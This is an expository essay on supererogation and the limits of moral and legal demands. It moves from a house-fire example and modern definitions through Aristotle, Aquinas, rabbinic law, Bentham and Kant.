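# Why societies enforce laws but seldom demand saintly conduct: duty, conduct beyond duty, and the limits of moral demands

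## Law, duty and conduct beyond duty

Laws and moral rules require only part of the conduct that people think good. Courts punish theft and assault, friends blame a person who breaks a promise, and almost everyone admires great sacrifice without demanding it. Philosophers call such sacrifice *supererogatory*, meaning morally good but not required. The word comes from a Latin verb for paying out more than one owes. Catholic theologians developed a doctrine of such conduct centuries ago, but the modern philosophical literature dates from 1958, when the British philosopher J. O. Urmson published the article "Saints and Heroes".

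### A house on fire

Suppose a house burns at night with a family asleep inside, and a neighbour across the street sees the flames. Anyone who started the fire on purpose broke the law and faces punishment. The neighbour, who had no part in it, should phone the fire brigade. Phoning is a *moral requirement*, or duty, which means that not doing it is wrong and that a person who fails to do it without an excuse is open to blame. Some countries also make it a legal duty by punishing people who fail to help a stranger when help is easy and safe.

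The neighbour could also run into the burning house, as some people do. In April 2012 Cory Booker, then the mayor of Newark, New Jersey, came home to find a neighbour's house on fire. He fought off a member of his security staff who tried to hold him back, and brought a woman out from the second floor. Archer (2015) recounts the rescue in *Are Acts of Supererogation Always Praiseworthy?* If Booker had phoned the fire department and waited on the pavement, nobody could have accused him of neglecting a duty. Firefighters on shift are different, because entering burning houses is their job. Neighbours are also not required to spend the following years nursing the survivors, though some people do.

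A *sanction* is whatever makes people suffer for breaking a rule. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, also used a fire to distinguish kinds of sanction, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A man loses his goods in a blaze. If he forgot to put out his candle, he has suffered the physical sanction, which works through the ordinary course of nature. If a magistrate ordered the burning, the sanction was political. If his neighbours let the goods burn because they disliked his moral character, it was moral or popular, and if God sent the fire for his sins, it was religious. Bentham did not list conscience separately. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), added it as an internal sanction, the pain people feel when they violate their own sense of duty. The sanctions that matter for the neighbour are therefore legal punishment,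 other people's blame, and guilt.

| Conduct | Law | Other people | Own conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the fire | Punishment | Blame | Guilt |
| Failing to phone | Punishment in some countries | Blame | Guilt |
| Staying outside after phoning | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps sorrow, but no deserved guilt |
| Declining to nurse the survivors for years | Nothing | Nothing | Perhaps sorrow, but no deserved guilt |

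The table shows what a person deserves, which can differ from what the person suffers. In a country without a rescue law, a neighbour who secretly watches the fire, phones nobody and feels no guilt escapes all three sanctions but has still done wrong. Another who phoned at once may feel guilty for decades about not rescuing a child he had no duty to rescue. This is why Mill based his account of wrongness on what people deserve. He argued that calling an act wrong implies that the person ought to be punished for it by law, by the opinion of others or by conscience. Whether anyone should impose the penalty is a separate question, because there may be good reasons not to trust a magistrate with so much power. Mill also noted that we may dislike or even despise people for not doing something without blaming them, because we accept that they had no obligation to do it.

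### The fourth class of acts

Moral philosophers long classed acts as required, indifferent or forbidden. Phoning is required, starting the fire is forbidden, and it is indifferent whether the neighbour phones from the kitchen or the garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) defines a required act as good to do and bad not to do, a forbidden act as bad to do and good not to do, and an indifferent act as neither good to do nor bad not to do.

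Running into the house fits none of these classes, because it is good to do but not bad, or at least not wrong, to leave undone. Urmson's examples included a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Pybus, in *Saints and Heroes* (1982), rejected Urmson's conclusion but summarised his argument that we could not tell the other soldiers they should have done the same, yet "permissible" is too weak a word for an act that earns moral praise. As Horgan and Timmons (2010) describe it, the old scheme counted all acts that are neither required nor forbidden as morally indifferent, so acts like the soldier's need a fourth class. The old scheme has kept some defenders. Chopra, in *Professor Urmson on 'Saints and Heroes'*, thought that Urmson had stated it in a needlessly implausible form and that it should not be abandoned so soon.

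It is less clear how much belongs in the new class. Its wording covers falling on a grenade or entering a burning house to save others, but also lending an umbrella. Thirty years after his article, Urmson regretted bringing the theological word "supererogation" into moral philosophy, because it had become a single label for heroism, good manners and self-denial. He also thought that four classes were as over-simple as three. His complaint is partly fair, but small favours are a problem for the threefold scheme just as heroism is, since they too are good and not required.

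Some philosophers also look for a negative counterpart to conduct beyond duty, *suberogatory* acts, which are bad to do but not wrong. The usual example is lingering over a restaurant table while other people wait for it. Nobody has found a convincing case on a larger scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a plausible reason. A moral code exists to forbid seriously bad conduct, but it cannot require all good conduct because goodness has no upper limit.

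### Three definitions and their troubles

The most common definition of conduct beyond duty is "good but not required", but it is too broad. Suppose the neighbour never phones for help but carries blankets out for the family. Bringing blankets is good and not required, yet he has failed in his duty. Fritts and Miller (2020), who deny in *Must We Be Perfect?* that any act lies beyond duty, give a similar example about charity. If utilitarianism is true, and people must always do whatever has the best results for everyone, a donor ought to choose the most effective charity. A gift to a less effective one is good and not required, but it falls short of what the donor owed. Readers who reject utilitarianism can dismiss this example, but they will have more trouble with the paper's example of a parent who gives a child an extra apple. This is good, and no duty called for it at that moment, but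 it hardly shows exceptional virtue.

The same definition also excludes too much. Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, imagines a person who promises £100 and hands over £200. The payment does what duty requires and exceeds it in one act. Here one can call the first £100 the duty and the second the extra, but not every act divides this way. Suppose someone has to break bad news and may do it by email, which is easier for the sender, or face to face, which is kinder. The whole face-to-face conversation fulfils the duty, and the whole of it goes beyond the email, so it cannot be split into a required part and an extra part.

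Many philosophers have preferred to define conduct beyond duty as conduct that is praiseworthy to do but not blameworthy to omit. Archer tests this definition with a misanthropic candidate for mayor who has evil plans and hears a child scream in a burning building. She could phone the fire brigade, but she remembers the good press that Cory Booker got for a similar rescue and runs in to win votes, with no concern for the child. Her act is optional and better than phoning, but she deserves no moral praise for it. If that is right, an act can go beyond duty without being praiseworthy. This conclusion depends on separating the worth of an act from its motive. On theories where rightness consists in having good motives, the candidate acts wrongly. The definition also has trouble with acts that are duties but may not be blameworthy to omit. A neighbour who freezes in terror and cannot dial may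 deserve no blame, even though phoning was his duty. And people often receive praise for only doing their duty, when doing it meant mastering real fear.

The remaining approach is comparative. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons* (2023), define a supererogatory act as one that is optional and morally better than some permissible alternative. This works well for the fire. Running in is better than phoning and waiting, which is permissible, while the man with the blankets does not qualify because he was required to phone. But the definition needs an independent account of "optional". Without one, as Benn points out, every permissible act except the least good one would count as going beyond duty.

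*Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation* (Portmore, 2016) finds that *imperfect* duties raise a further difficulty for the comparative definition. Unlike a *perfect* duty, which specifies the act owed, an imperfect duty sets an aim, such as helping others, and lets people choose when and how much to do. Suppose someone who has helped nobody all year gives one afternoon to a shelter. She could permissibly have stayed at home that day, and going was better, so the comparative definition counts her afternoon as beyond duty, even though she has barely begun to do her share.

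Benn solves this by defining the bare minimum as whichever permissible act costs the person least. An act is optional in the relevant sense if it costs more than that, or risks costing more. The extra cost can be small. Someone who finds £20, may permissibly keep it, and gives £10 to charity has gone beyond the minimum, despite ending up richer. Horgan and Timmons object with the case of Olivia, who offers a widowed neighbour a spare baseball ticket that is no use to her. Olivia loses nothing, yet the offer looks like a kindness beyond duty. Benn replies that if giving the ticket away really costs no more than keeping it, both acts are the bare minimum. This reply is consistent, but it is an odd way to describe a kind act, and people who find it odd will doubt that cost alone determines whether an act goes beyond duty.

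None of the definitions gets every case right. The comparative one does best, mainly because it concerns only the act, so the person's character can be judged separately.

### Judging acts and judging people

Rules apply to acts. Under the rule "Phone for help if you see a house on fire", a neighbour who phones has complied as fully as a saint who does. Courage and generosity are qualities of people, and they come in degrees with no upper limit, so we can always imagine someone more generous. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Supererogation* (2013) traces much of the puzzlement about conduct beyond duty to this mismatch between duty, which is all or nothing, and value and virtue, which are matters of degree. Both fit easily enough within an institution such as an army, which gives orders that soldiers either obey or disobey and also awards medals for courage.

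A rule that binds everyone has to be one that people in general can follow, and everyone needs to know when they have done enough. Ideals do not have to meet either condition, so a society can admire a life of great devotion without expecting most of its members to lead one.

The verdict on an act can therefore differ from the verdict on the person who did it. If the neighbour phones promptly, lends blankets, and then spends a week complaining about the noise of the sirens, he has done his duty but shown himself to be small-minded. Archer mentions the philosopher Gregory Trianosky's distinction between blame for a wrong act and blame for a bad character trait. Only the second kind fits this man, and it resembles the dislike that Mill distinguished from holding someone to an obligation.

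A good act done from a poor motive is harder to classify. *Intentions, Motives and Supererogation* (Benn, 2018) compares Amy, who risks her life to save a drowning man because his plight moves her, with Beth, who saves a man to get her name in the paper. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute agree that Beth deserves no praise, but they disagree about whether her rescue was supererogatory. If the category sorts acts, her rescue qualifies, because it saved the man's life and she was free not to attempt it. Those who deny that it was supererogatory are using the category partly to honour people.

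### The paradox of supererogation

The comparative definition makes the puzzle about conduct beyond duty easy to state. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz ask how it could be permissible to do the worse of two acts.

They show why the question matters with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone owns a scarce drug. One acquaintance needs all of it to survive, and five other people need only a fifth each. Most people think the owner must save the five, other things being equal, and they seem to infer this from saving five being better than saving one. This inference assumes that people have a duty to do whatever they have most reason to do.

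The principle doesn't require a bystander to run into the fire if he has almost no chance of reaching anyone, because his death would do no good. But if the stairs are clear and the child is near the door, so that running in is the best thing the neighbour could do even counting the danger to him, the principle makes it wrong for him to stay outside. The same reasoning leaves the fourth class empty. A supererogatory act has to be better than some permissible alternative, and if people must always do what is best, no worse alternative is permissible.

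Few people can accept this conclusion in every case. If the owner of the drug will die without it, she seems free to keep it, even though five lives outnumber one. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz have a friend who gave a kidney to a stranger. They think it far better that she did, but it would be strange to say that the stranger was entitled to the kidney.

The natural reply is that the danger to the neighbour is a strong enough reason to stay outside that it cancels the duty to go in. But if the two reasons are equally strong, it is no longer clear why going in is better, a problem Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz call the shadow paradox. The reply makes the rescue optional but no longer explains why it is admirable. An exact balance would also mean that making the stairs slightly safer turned the rescue into a duty, whereas people ordinarily think that it stays optional across a wide range of risks.

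Philosophers have answered the paradox by denying that supererogation exists, by looking for conditions that suspend a duty, or by denying that the best act is a duty in the first place. Fritts and Miller deny that supererogation exists and hold that the best act is always required. They soften this view by allowing several acts to tie for best and by taking no fixed position on when people deserve blame, so the neighbour who stays on the pavement might do wrong and still be blameless. But if nearly everyone does wrong nearly all the time and almost nobody should feel guilty or be reproached for it, "wrong" no longer has the connection to deserved sanctions that Mill thought gave the word its meaning.

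Two separate disputes remain, one for each of the neighbour's choices. Everyone agrees that he should phone, but some countries punish him for failing to, while others leave him to public opinion and his own conscience. This dispute is about which duties a society should enforce, and by which sanction. Even without courts or public opinion, running in would raise the question of how much morality itself may require of a person.

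## Laws for everyone, counsels for a few: from Aristotle to the Reformation

Whether a country should punish a neighbour who never phones depends partly on what laws are for. Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, thought laws exist to make people good. If he was right, it is hard to see why lawmakers should punish arson but not cowardice or greed. Thomas Aquinas, who adopted much of Aristotle's theory in the thirteenth century, gave reasons for leaving some vices unpunished, many of which appeal to people who do not share his religion.

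### Aristotle on law and habit

In the last chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how people become virtuous. He doubts that arguments can do much. They encourage young people who already love what is noble, but he thinks most people avoid bad acts out of fear of punishment, not because the acts are shameful. Most people have never enjoyed acting well, so talk of its pleasures means nothing to them. He thinks good habits have to come first, just as a farmer works the soil before sowing.

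Aristotle thought that forming those habits takes laws. Few people enjoy living temperately, least of all when young, so they have to be kept at it until they are used to it and it stops being painful. A father's orders lack the necessary force, and people hate a man who thwarts their impulses even when he is right, but they do not find a good law burdensome in the same way. Aristotle therefore wanted laws to govern the upbringing of children and, since adults have to keep practising, the whole of life. Sparta was almost the only state he knew of whose lawgiver had tried this. Elsewhere men lived like the Cyclopes, each laying down the law to his own wife and children.

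Aristotle saw that individual training has an advantage over uniform training. A parent can suit it to the child, just as a boxing coach does not teach every pupil the same style. But he concluded that a parent who wants to do this well should learn to think like a legislator.

If the purpose of law is to form character, every vice is a legislator's business. But Aristotle gives little evidence that law can form character. Sparta is his only example, and he does not claim in this chapter that the Spartans turned out well. Practicing temperance under threat may explain why people stop minding it, but not how they come to love it, and he thinks a good person must love what is noble. He says that even with every good influence, perhaps we should be content with "some tincture of virtue".

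Aristotle has very little to say about conduct beyond duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this surprising, since he writes about both duties and ideals. It is less surprising given that he asks what an excellent person would do, and such a person has no interest in doing only the minimum required. Modern virtue ethicists, following Aristotle, also say little about conduct beyond duty.

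### Aquinas on how much law can ask

Aquinas, a Dominican friar, devoted three consecutive questions of his *Summa Theologiae* to the purpose of human law, its reach and how it may change. The first, *Of Human Law* (question 95), begins with a version of Aristotle's theory of training. People are born with an aptitude for virtue but have to acquire virtue itself, just as they are born with reason and hands but have to make their own clothes. A father's advice is enough for young people of good disposition, but others respond only to force and fear, which at least make them leave their neighbours in peace. In time they may come to do willingly what they first did from fear.

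For Aquinas, law aims at both peace and virtue, and it can achieve peace without virtue. A law that keeps a thief at home is useful even if he resents it, whereas on Aristotle's theory a law fails if it leaves people's characters unchanged.

In question 96, *The Force of Human Law*, he asks whether human law should suppress all vices. There is a good case for saying yes. Lawmakers want citizens to be virtuous, and nobody is virtuous who still has vices. Aquinas answers no, and the argument goes as follows:

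1. A law is a measure of conduct, and a measure has to suit whatever it measures.
2. Lawmakers must therefore fit laws to the condition of the people who will live under them. Aquinas takes from Isidore of Seville, a bishop of the early Middle Ages, the rule that a law must be possible, given both human nature and the customs of the country.
3. What people can do depends on their habits. A virtuous man can do things that a man without virtue cannot, just as an adult can do things that a child cannot, and this is why we allow children many things that we punish in adults.
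4. Human laws are for the multitude, and most of the multitude are not perfect in virtue.
5. Lawmakers should therefore forbid only the graver vices, which most people can avoid. These are chiefly the ones that harm others, such as murder and theft, because no society could survive without forbidding them.

In the house fire, the argument permits a law against arson and probably one requiring a phone call, since nearly everyone can make one. It rules out a general law requiring people to run into burning houses. Firefighters can have stricter rules because Aquinas allows special laws for people, such as soldiers, who do special work for the common good.

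Aquinas wrote that human law forbids "chiefly" the vices that harm others, so it could still forbid a grave vice that hurt nobody else if most people were able to avoid it. He also put no kind of vice permanently beyond the law's reach. In the wording of the 1947 English edition of *The Summa Theologica*, human law leads people to virtue "not suddenly, but gradually". If the laws work, more people acquire good habits and become capable of better conduct, and lawmakers can ask more of them. On this argument, the law tolerates citizens' lesser vices because they aren't ready to give them up, not because they have a right to keep them.

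A weakness of the argument is that some people cannot yet resist stealing. If a law must be possible for those it binds, a ban on theft is too strict for them. Yet in question 95 Aquinas says that force and fear must restrain such people. Putting society's survival first is reasonable, but it means that a law need only be possible for most people. The rule prevents lawmakers from making criminals of the majority but does little to protect individuals who can't comply.

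Aquinas also warns that if lawmakers impose on ordinary people a standard fit for the virtuous, those who cannot bear it will break out into worse evils. He illustrates this with two biblical images, a man who blows his nose so hard that it bleeds and new wine that bursts old wineskins. In his reading, the wine stands for the precepts of a perfect life and the wineskins for imperfect men, who come to despise the precepts and do worse things out of contempt. He seems to fear that this contempt can spread to rules that people would otherwise have kept. The fear is plausible, but he gives no example of a city where this happened, and we would need evidence about people living under strict laws to know how often he is right.

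In article 3 Aquinas turns from forbidding vices to commanding virtues. Every virtue can serve the common good, so lawmakers may command acts of any virtue, but they should command only those that do serve it, either directly or by training citizens in good order. Aquinas then separates what a person does from the way he does it. A commander can order a soldier to hold his position, which is a brave thing to do, but not to hold it as a brave man would, because that requires already having the virtue. Lawmakers hope that citizens will come to act this way, but they cannot command it.

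The threat of a fine may likewise get the neighbour to phone the fire brigade, but it can't make him care about the family. This argument doesn't depend on the claim that most people are imperfect. It limits what lawmakers can achieve by compulsion, but not how much outward conduct they may compel. If a state seized nine-tenths of a rich man's money for the poor, he wouldn't become generous, but the poor would still have the money. To object to such a law, Aquinas would have to go back to what most people can bear, or to his rule in article 4 that burdens are just only if lawmakers distribute them proportionately.

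### Precepts, counsels and the treasury of merit

Aquinas believed that God punishes the many sins that human law does not. But in Catholic teaching, even God does not command everything good. The main text is Matthew 19, in which a man asks Jesus what he must do to gain eternal life. Jesus tells him to keep the commandments, and adds that if he wants to be perfect he should sell what he has and give to the poor. The commandments are *precepts*, which bind everyone, while the advice to sell everything is a *counsel* for those who seek perfection. The early theologians known as the Church Fathers found two more counsels in the New Testament, chastity and obedience, and monks and nuns took vows to follow all three. The Fathers thought virginity better than marriage, though they did not consider marriage a sin.

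Aquinas gave the fullest account of why the counsels matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that they offer a surer way to eternal life and aim at something higher than keeping the commandments. Precepts apply to everyone, while counsels are for the few who have the capacity and inclination to follow them. He did not draw a sharp boundary between the two, however, and it isn't clear from his writing whether loving one's enemies is a precept or a counsel, or whether giving alms is a duty.

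The word *supererogation* goes back to the Latin New Testament, where it first appears in the parable of the Good Samaritan. The Samaritan leaves an injured stranger with an innkeeper and promises to repay whatever more the innkeeper spends on his care. Later theologians built on this idea of payment. They reasoned that Jesus and the saints had done far more than their own salvation required, and that their surplus merit formed a Spiritual Treasury of the Church. The pope and bishops could draw on it to grant indulgences, which reduced what other believers owed for their sins. At first sinners earned indulgences by joining the Crusades, and later they could get them by giving the Church money.

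The doctrine of the treasury of merit assumes that merit can be added up and that one person's surplus can be transferred to another. The distinction between precepts and counsels requires neither assumption. Someone who says that Cory Booker had no duty to enter his neighbour's burning house assumes only that duty has limits.

### The Reformers' reply

Martin Luther, John Calvin and later Anglican theologians attacked both the sale of indulgences and the theory behind it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises their argument, no human being, not even a saint, can do everything that duty requires, let alone more. Salvation comes from God's grace alone, not from works. On this view, even martyrdom, which Catholics regarded as the clearest case of going beyond duty, is obligatory.

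If God already commands every good act, no good act can go beyond duty, and a man who runs into a fire to save someone does only what he owes, whether or not he has met his other duties. The claim that everyone falls short of duty does not rule out going beyond it. A man who has failed to repay his debts may still go beyond duty when he runs into the fire. A Reformer could answer that the man owes all his duties to God, so anything extra he does only makes up for what he failed to do elsewhere. But that answer treats duty as a single running account, which is the picture behind the treasury of merit.

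A Lutheran magistrate, who rejects the distinction between binding commands and optional counsels, still punishes thieves but not people who decline to become martyrs. He can no longer justify this by saying that martyrdom is optional, so he has to argue that courts cannot usefully demand it. Aquinas's arguments about human law would help him, because they do not mention the counsels.

The Reformers' view also makes it harder to explain why we should blame one neighbour and thank another, since it holds that saints and sinners alike fall hopelessly short. Fritts and Miller, who also hold that the best act is always required, face a similar difficulty and try to ease it by separating wrongness from blame. The Reformers relied on forgiveness. In their theology, God owes nobody grace, so his gift of it is the one thing that clearly goes beyond duty.

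### Beyond the line of the law

Rabbis argued over a similar question in Jewish law, or *halakha*. They call doing more than the law strictly requires *lifnim mishurat hadin*. The phrase can mean "within the line of the law", though most readers take it to mean "beyond the line of the law". Zimmerman's *Din and Lifnim Mi-shurat Ha-din* collects cases from the Talmud, the central compilation of rabbinic law and debate. In one, a woman asked Rabbi Chiya, an expert money changer, whether a coin was good, and he said it was. The next day she told him nobody would accept it. As an expert he was not liable, but he had the coin replaced and the loss written in his ledger as a bad deal.

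In another story from the Talmud, porters broke a keg of wine that belonged to Rabba bar Bar-Chanan, and he took their cloaks as payment. Rav, a leading authority, told him to return them. When the porters said they were poor and hungry and had worked all day, Rav told him to pay their wages as well. Both times Rabba asked whether this was the law, and Rav said yes, quoting a verse from Proverbs about the way of the good and the paths of the righteous. The Talmud even says that Jerusalem fell because its people insisted on the letter of the law.

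If Rav was right, it is unclear how Rabba was going beyond the law. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi also known as Ramban, held that going beyond the law is a duty for everyone. In his commentary on the command to be holy, *Ramban on Leviticus 19.2*, he describes a man who breaks no specific rule but gorges himself on permitted meat and wine and talks as foully as he likes. He calls such a man "a sordid person within the permissible realm of the Torah". Nahmanides says God added general commands to address what the particular ones leave out. The command to do what is right and good, for example, follows the rules against theft and fraud and covers generosity beyond the strict line of justice.

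The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *The Right and the Good* quotes at length a passage on Deuteronomy in which Nahmanides explains why the Torah includes a general command. No text could list all of a person's dealings with neighbours and friends, or the arrangements of every society, so the Torah gives many examples and then tells people to do the right and the good in everything else. Like the Reformers, Nahmanides brings generous conduct under God's command. But his argument rests on the incompleteness of rules, not on human sinfulness, so he does not need to deny that people can do what God asks of them.

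Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher and codifier of Jewish law, wrote in his code, translated in part in OU Torah's *Wisdom vs. Piety*, that a person who moves from pride to the midpoint between extremes is wise, while one who goes further, toward complete lowliness, is pious. The commandment is to follow the middle path, and the pious of earlier generations who left it went beyond the letter of the law. The midpoint resembles Aristotle's idea that virtue lies in a mean, but Aristotle would have counted too much humility as a fault. Friedberg (2019), in *… Hasidut Leads to Ruah Haqodesh …*, argues that Maimonides began as a conventional Aristotelian, but that rabbinic traditions about imitating God later persuaded him to rank the pious person above the merely virtuous one.

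Nahmanides says that God commands such conduct, and Maimonides says that the commandment does not require it. The contrast is real but imperfect, because the Talmudic cases are about people giving up money or legal claims, whereas Maimonides in this passage is writing about traits of character. Eisen (1999), in *"Lifnim Mi-Shurat Ha-Din" in Maimonides' "Mishneh Torah"*, calls his definition intriguing compared with rabbinic usage. A person could consistently agree with Nahmanides that employers must sometimes forgive poor porters and with Maimonides that nobody has to be abjectly humble.

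Rabbis also disagreed about whether a court could compel a person to go beyond the letter of the law. Zimmerman reports that the medieval authority the Rosh said no, while the Mordekhai, a work of the same period, allowed it. A later commentator, the Bach, recorded a custom of compelling the wealthy, who could afford it. Another held that distinguished people had a duty to do so because of their standing, which would explain why Rav was so hard on Rabba. These rabbis used differences in capacity to ask more of the few, whereas Aquinas used them mainly to excuse the majority.

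If authorities can compel conduct beyond the law, the category seems to disappear. Schremer (2024), in *Lifnim Mi-shurat Ha-din as Halakhic Criticism*, finds it paradoxical for authorities to demand that people set the law aside and follow another norm, because the demand implies a negative judgement on the law. That fits the case of the porters well, since the law entitled Rabba to damages and Rav told him to give them up. It fits Nahmanides less well, because he regards the specific rules as incomplete, not mistaken. It is harder to enlist Judaism on the side of the Reformers. *Does Judaism Recognize the Supererogatory?* presents a Jewish argument that nothing lies beyond duty, but concludes that no such argument does justice to the tradition.

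### Which of Aquinas's reasons need God

Most of what Aquinas says about human law does not depend on his theology. His rule that laws must be possible to obey assumes only that demanding what people cannot do is unfair and pointless, and that most people are not very virtuous. His point about murder and theft rests on what a society needs to survive. He quotes the Bible to illustrate his warning about worse evils, but whether the warning is right depends on how people behave. His argument that nobody can command the manner of a virtuous act rests on what virtue is.

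Aquinas brings God into the argument in his replies to objections. One objection is that human law comes from natural law, the moral law that people know by reason, and natural law forbids every vice. Aquinas answers that human law falls short of God's eternal law, and quotes Augustine's remark that God's providence will punish much that states leave alone. Without providence, some cruel and selfish people will never suffer for what they did, except through other people's blame or their own guilt. But the case for limited laws still holds, because it does not depend on anyone else punishing the lesser vices that courts leave alone. Aquinas also thinks that just laws bind the conscience because they derive from eternal law, so a secular writer needs another account of why we should obey them.

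The counsels depend much more heavily on theology. Poverty, chastity and obedience are obviously better than ordinary life only to someone who believes that they bring people closer to God. Modern philosophers kept the structure but replaced the monks with soldiers who throw themselves on grenades. They thereby lost Aquinas's explanation of why the better course is optional, which is that Jesus offered it as advice. Aquinas's arguments about human law cannot replace that explanation, because they rest on what most people can manage. Suppose the neighbour across the street is a retired firefighter, fit and calm, who could reach the child more safely than anyone else. Aquinas says that many things we should permit in imperfect people would be intolerable in virtuous ones. Taken alone, that remark suggests that the firefighter has to go in, and that only people who could do little good inside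 are free to stay out.

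## Which duties may be compelled: Bentham, Kant and Mill, 1789 to 1865

Aquinas trusted God to deal with the vices that courts let pass. Bentham, Mill and the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant limited compulsion without relying on God to do so. Bentham weighed the harm punishment does, Kant considered what force can achieve, and Mill asked which conduct deserves a penalty of any kind.

### Bentham on the cost of punishment

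Bentham thought that laws should increase the total happiness of the community. Punishment makes people suffer, so he regarded all of it as an evil, which lawmakers may inflict only to prevent a greater one. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his 1789 book, he listed four situations in which it fails this test:

- It is *groundless* if the act did no harm on the whole, for instance because the person affected freely consented to it.
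- It is *inefficacious*, or useless, if the threat could not have influenced the person. Bentham's examples include laws that nobody published, small children, the insane, and people escaping a danger worse than the penalty.
- It is *unprofitable*, or too costly, if it causes more harm than it prevents.
- It is *needless* if something cheaper works as well. Bentham thought that the way to fight a harmful doctrine was to publish a reply, not to punish the author.

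A later chapter, *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, uses this list to separate legislation from private ethics, which Bentham defined as the art of directing one's own conduct. Both aim at happiness and concern everyone, so they differ only in the acts that each should try to control. Neither should try to control harmless acts. Where punishment cannot deter, private ethics also fails, since a man too drunk to fear prison will not be moved by his neighbours' disapproval either. The remaining cases are those where punishment would do more harm than it prevents, and Bentham called these the great field for private ethics working alone.

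Bentham counted four harms of enforcing a law: the frustration of people who obey it and go without something they wanted, the fear of those who break it, the pain of those who go to prison, and the distress of their families. These harms increase when an offence is hard to detect. Suppose an offence is worth £10 to the offender. If the courts caught everyone, a fine slightly above £10 would deter it. If they catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed £100. Bentham thought even this was guesswork, because people who are strongly tempted do not expect to be caught. The public may then suffer both the offence and the punishment.

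Bentham used this reasoning against severe laws on drunkenness and sex outside marriage. Officials could get evidence only by spreading fear through every household, which he thought would do far more harm than the offences. Rudeness and ingratitude are difficult to punish for a different reason, because nobody can define them precisely enough to keep courts from convicting innocent people.

Bentham divided duties to others into probity, which means not reducing their happiness, and beneficence, which means increasing it. He thought probity needed the law's help most. He left the details of beneficence mainly to private ethics, because in many cases a kind act does good only if the motive is kind. A friend's hospital visit, for example, is worth little if the law required it. This reason doesn't apply to gifts such as blankets, which warm people whatever the giver's motive, and Bentham did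 not claim it applied to every case. He thought the law could require a good deal more beneficence than it did, including a duty to save people in danger when the rescuer would lose nothing by it.

According to the philosopher Steven Sverdlik, Bentham's test for a crime is whether an act is both mischievous and profitable to punish. People can use evidence to argue about both conditions, which is an advantage, but the test makes the limits of the law depend on the cost of enforcement. A cheap device that detected drunkenness at home would remove one of Bentham's main objections to punishing it. He would still have doubted that legislators know better than drinkers what makes drinkers happy, but his objections do not include a right to be left alone.

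In Bentham's system, private ethics requires each person to do every act that promises to benefit the community on the whole, himself included. If the stairs are clear and the child is near the door, the neighbour ought to go in. Bentham gives good reasons for courts not to enforce every duty, but he does not explain why duty should require less than the best act.

### Kant on duties that nobody can enforce

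In *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant divided duties into duties of right, which a state can impose by law, and duties of virtue, which it cannot. Duties of virtue concern a person's ends, or aims. His argument that nobody else can enforce these duties appears in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, an English edition of another part of the same work.

Other people can force someone to act in ways that serve an end. A robber with a gun can make a man hand over his wallet, but he cannot make the man adopt the end of enriching him, because adopting an end is a free choice, and Kant thought a forced free choice was a contradiction. People can still hold themselves to an end out of respect for duty. Kant thought two ends are duties, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. One's own happiness is not a duty because people pursue it anyway, and other people's perfection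 is not a duty because they can become good only by their own efforts.

Kant derived the duty to help others from the fact that everyone wants help when in need. If someone wants others to care about his needs, he can will this as a universal law only if he also cares about theirs. A creditor, by contrast, has a right to the money but not to the debtor's goodwill, so a court can secure everything the debtor owes him.

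Kant's argument about ends does not limit how much outward conduct a state may compel, and neither does Aquinas's point that nobody can command the manner of a virtuous act. A state could still make everyone give a tenth of their income to the poor. If anything in Kant's theory excludes such a law, it is his principle for duties of right, which protect each person's freedom so far as it is consistent with everyone else's. Walking past a beggar does not interfere with his freedom, as robbing him would. A critic can reply that a starving man has little freedom left, so feeding him is a matter of right as well as of virtue.

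A duty of virtue requires an end, not a particular act, so it is an imperfect duty and leaves what Kant called *latitude*. A teacher who has made the happiness of others one of her ends could spend a free Saturday visiting her lonely father, working at a food bank or tutoring a struggling pupil. The duty does not settle which she should do, or how many Saturdays she should give. Kant used algebraic signs to show how such duties differ from strict ones. Helping earns merit, which he wrote as +a. Failing to help is a mere lack of virtue, written as 0, unless she has made it a principle not to help, which is a vice, written as −a. Paying a debt is a strict duty and earns no merit, because the creditor could have demanded the money.

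Kant thought people must sacrifice part of their welfare for others without hope of return, but he did not say how much. He also thought that a rule requiring everyone to give up their own happiness, their "true wants", would contradict itself if made a universal law. Readers often conclude that a person's own plans limit what she owes to others. The philosopher Katja Vogt argues instead that a person's concerns and talents limit her duties to others only when she has a duty to pursue those concerns and talents.

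### Can anyone exceed an imperfect duty?

Suppose the teacher works at the food bank every Saturday for ten years. Philosophers disagree about whether Kant's theory allows us to say that she went beyond her duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Thomas Hill (1971) among the interpreters who think Kant's theory leaves room for conduct beyond duty, and Marcia Baron (1987) for the opposite view of imperfect duties.

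How much Kant's duty to help others demands depends on what counts as a good enough reason not to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, which refers readers to Hill, includes some exceptions for inclination among the features of Kant's imperfect duties. If that is right, the teacher may skip a Saturday at the food bank because she would like to read a novel, and going is better than something else she was free to do. But Kant also wrote that latitude is not permission to make exceptions to the general policy of helping. It only lets one duty limit another, as when love of parents limits love of neighbours. On a strict reading, the teacher needs a rival duty, such as visiting her father, to stay away.

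Another argument against Hill's view is that if the duty is to have an end, nobody can exceed it by doing more good acts, because nobody can be more charitable than the duty requires. This may be true of the end, but it doesn't show that any particular act was required. The teacher would have done nothing wrong by reading the novel on any single Saturday. Kant allowed that people may do more or less within the latitude the duty leaves, and he warned against the "fantastically virtuous" person who looks for a duty in every decision and so turns virtue into a tyranny. These remarks favour Hill, though the passage about exceptions remains awkward for him.

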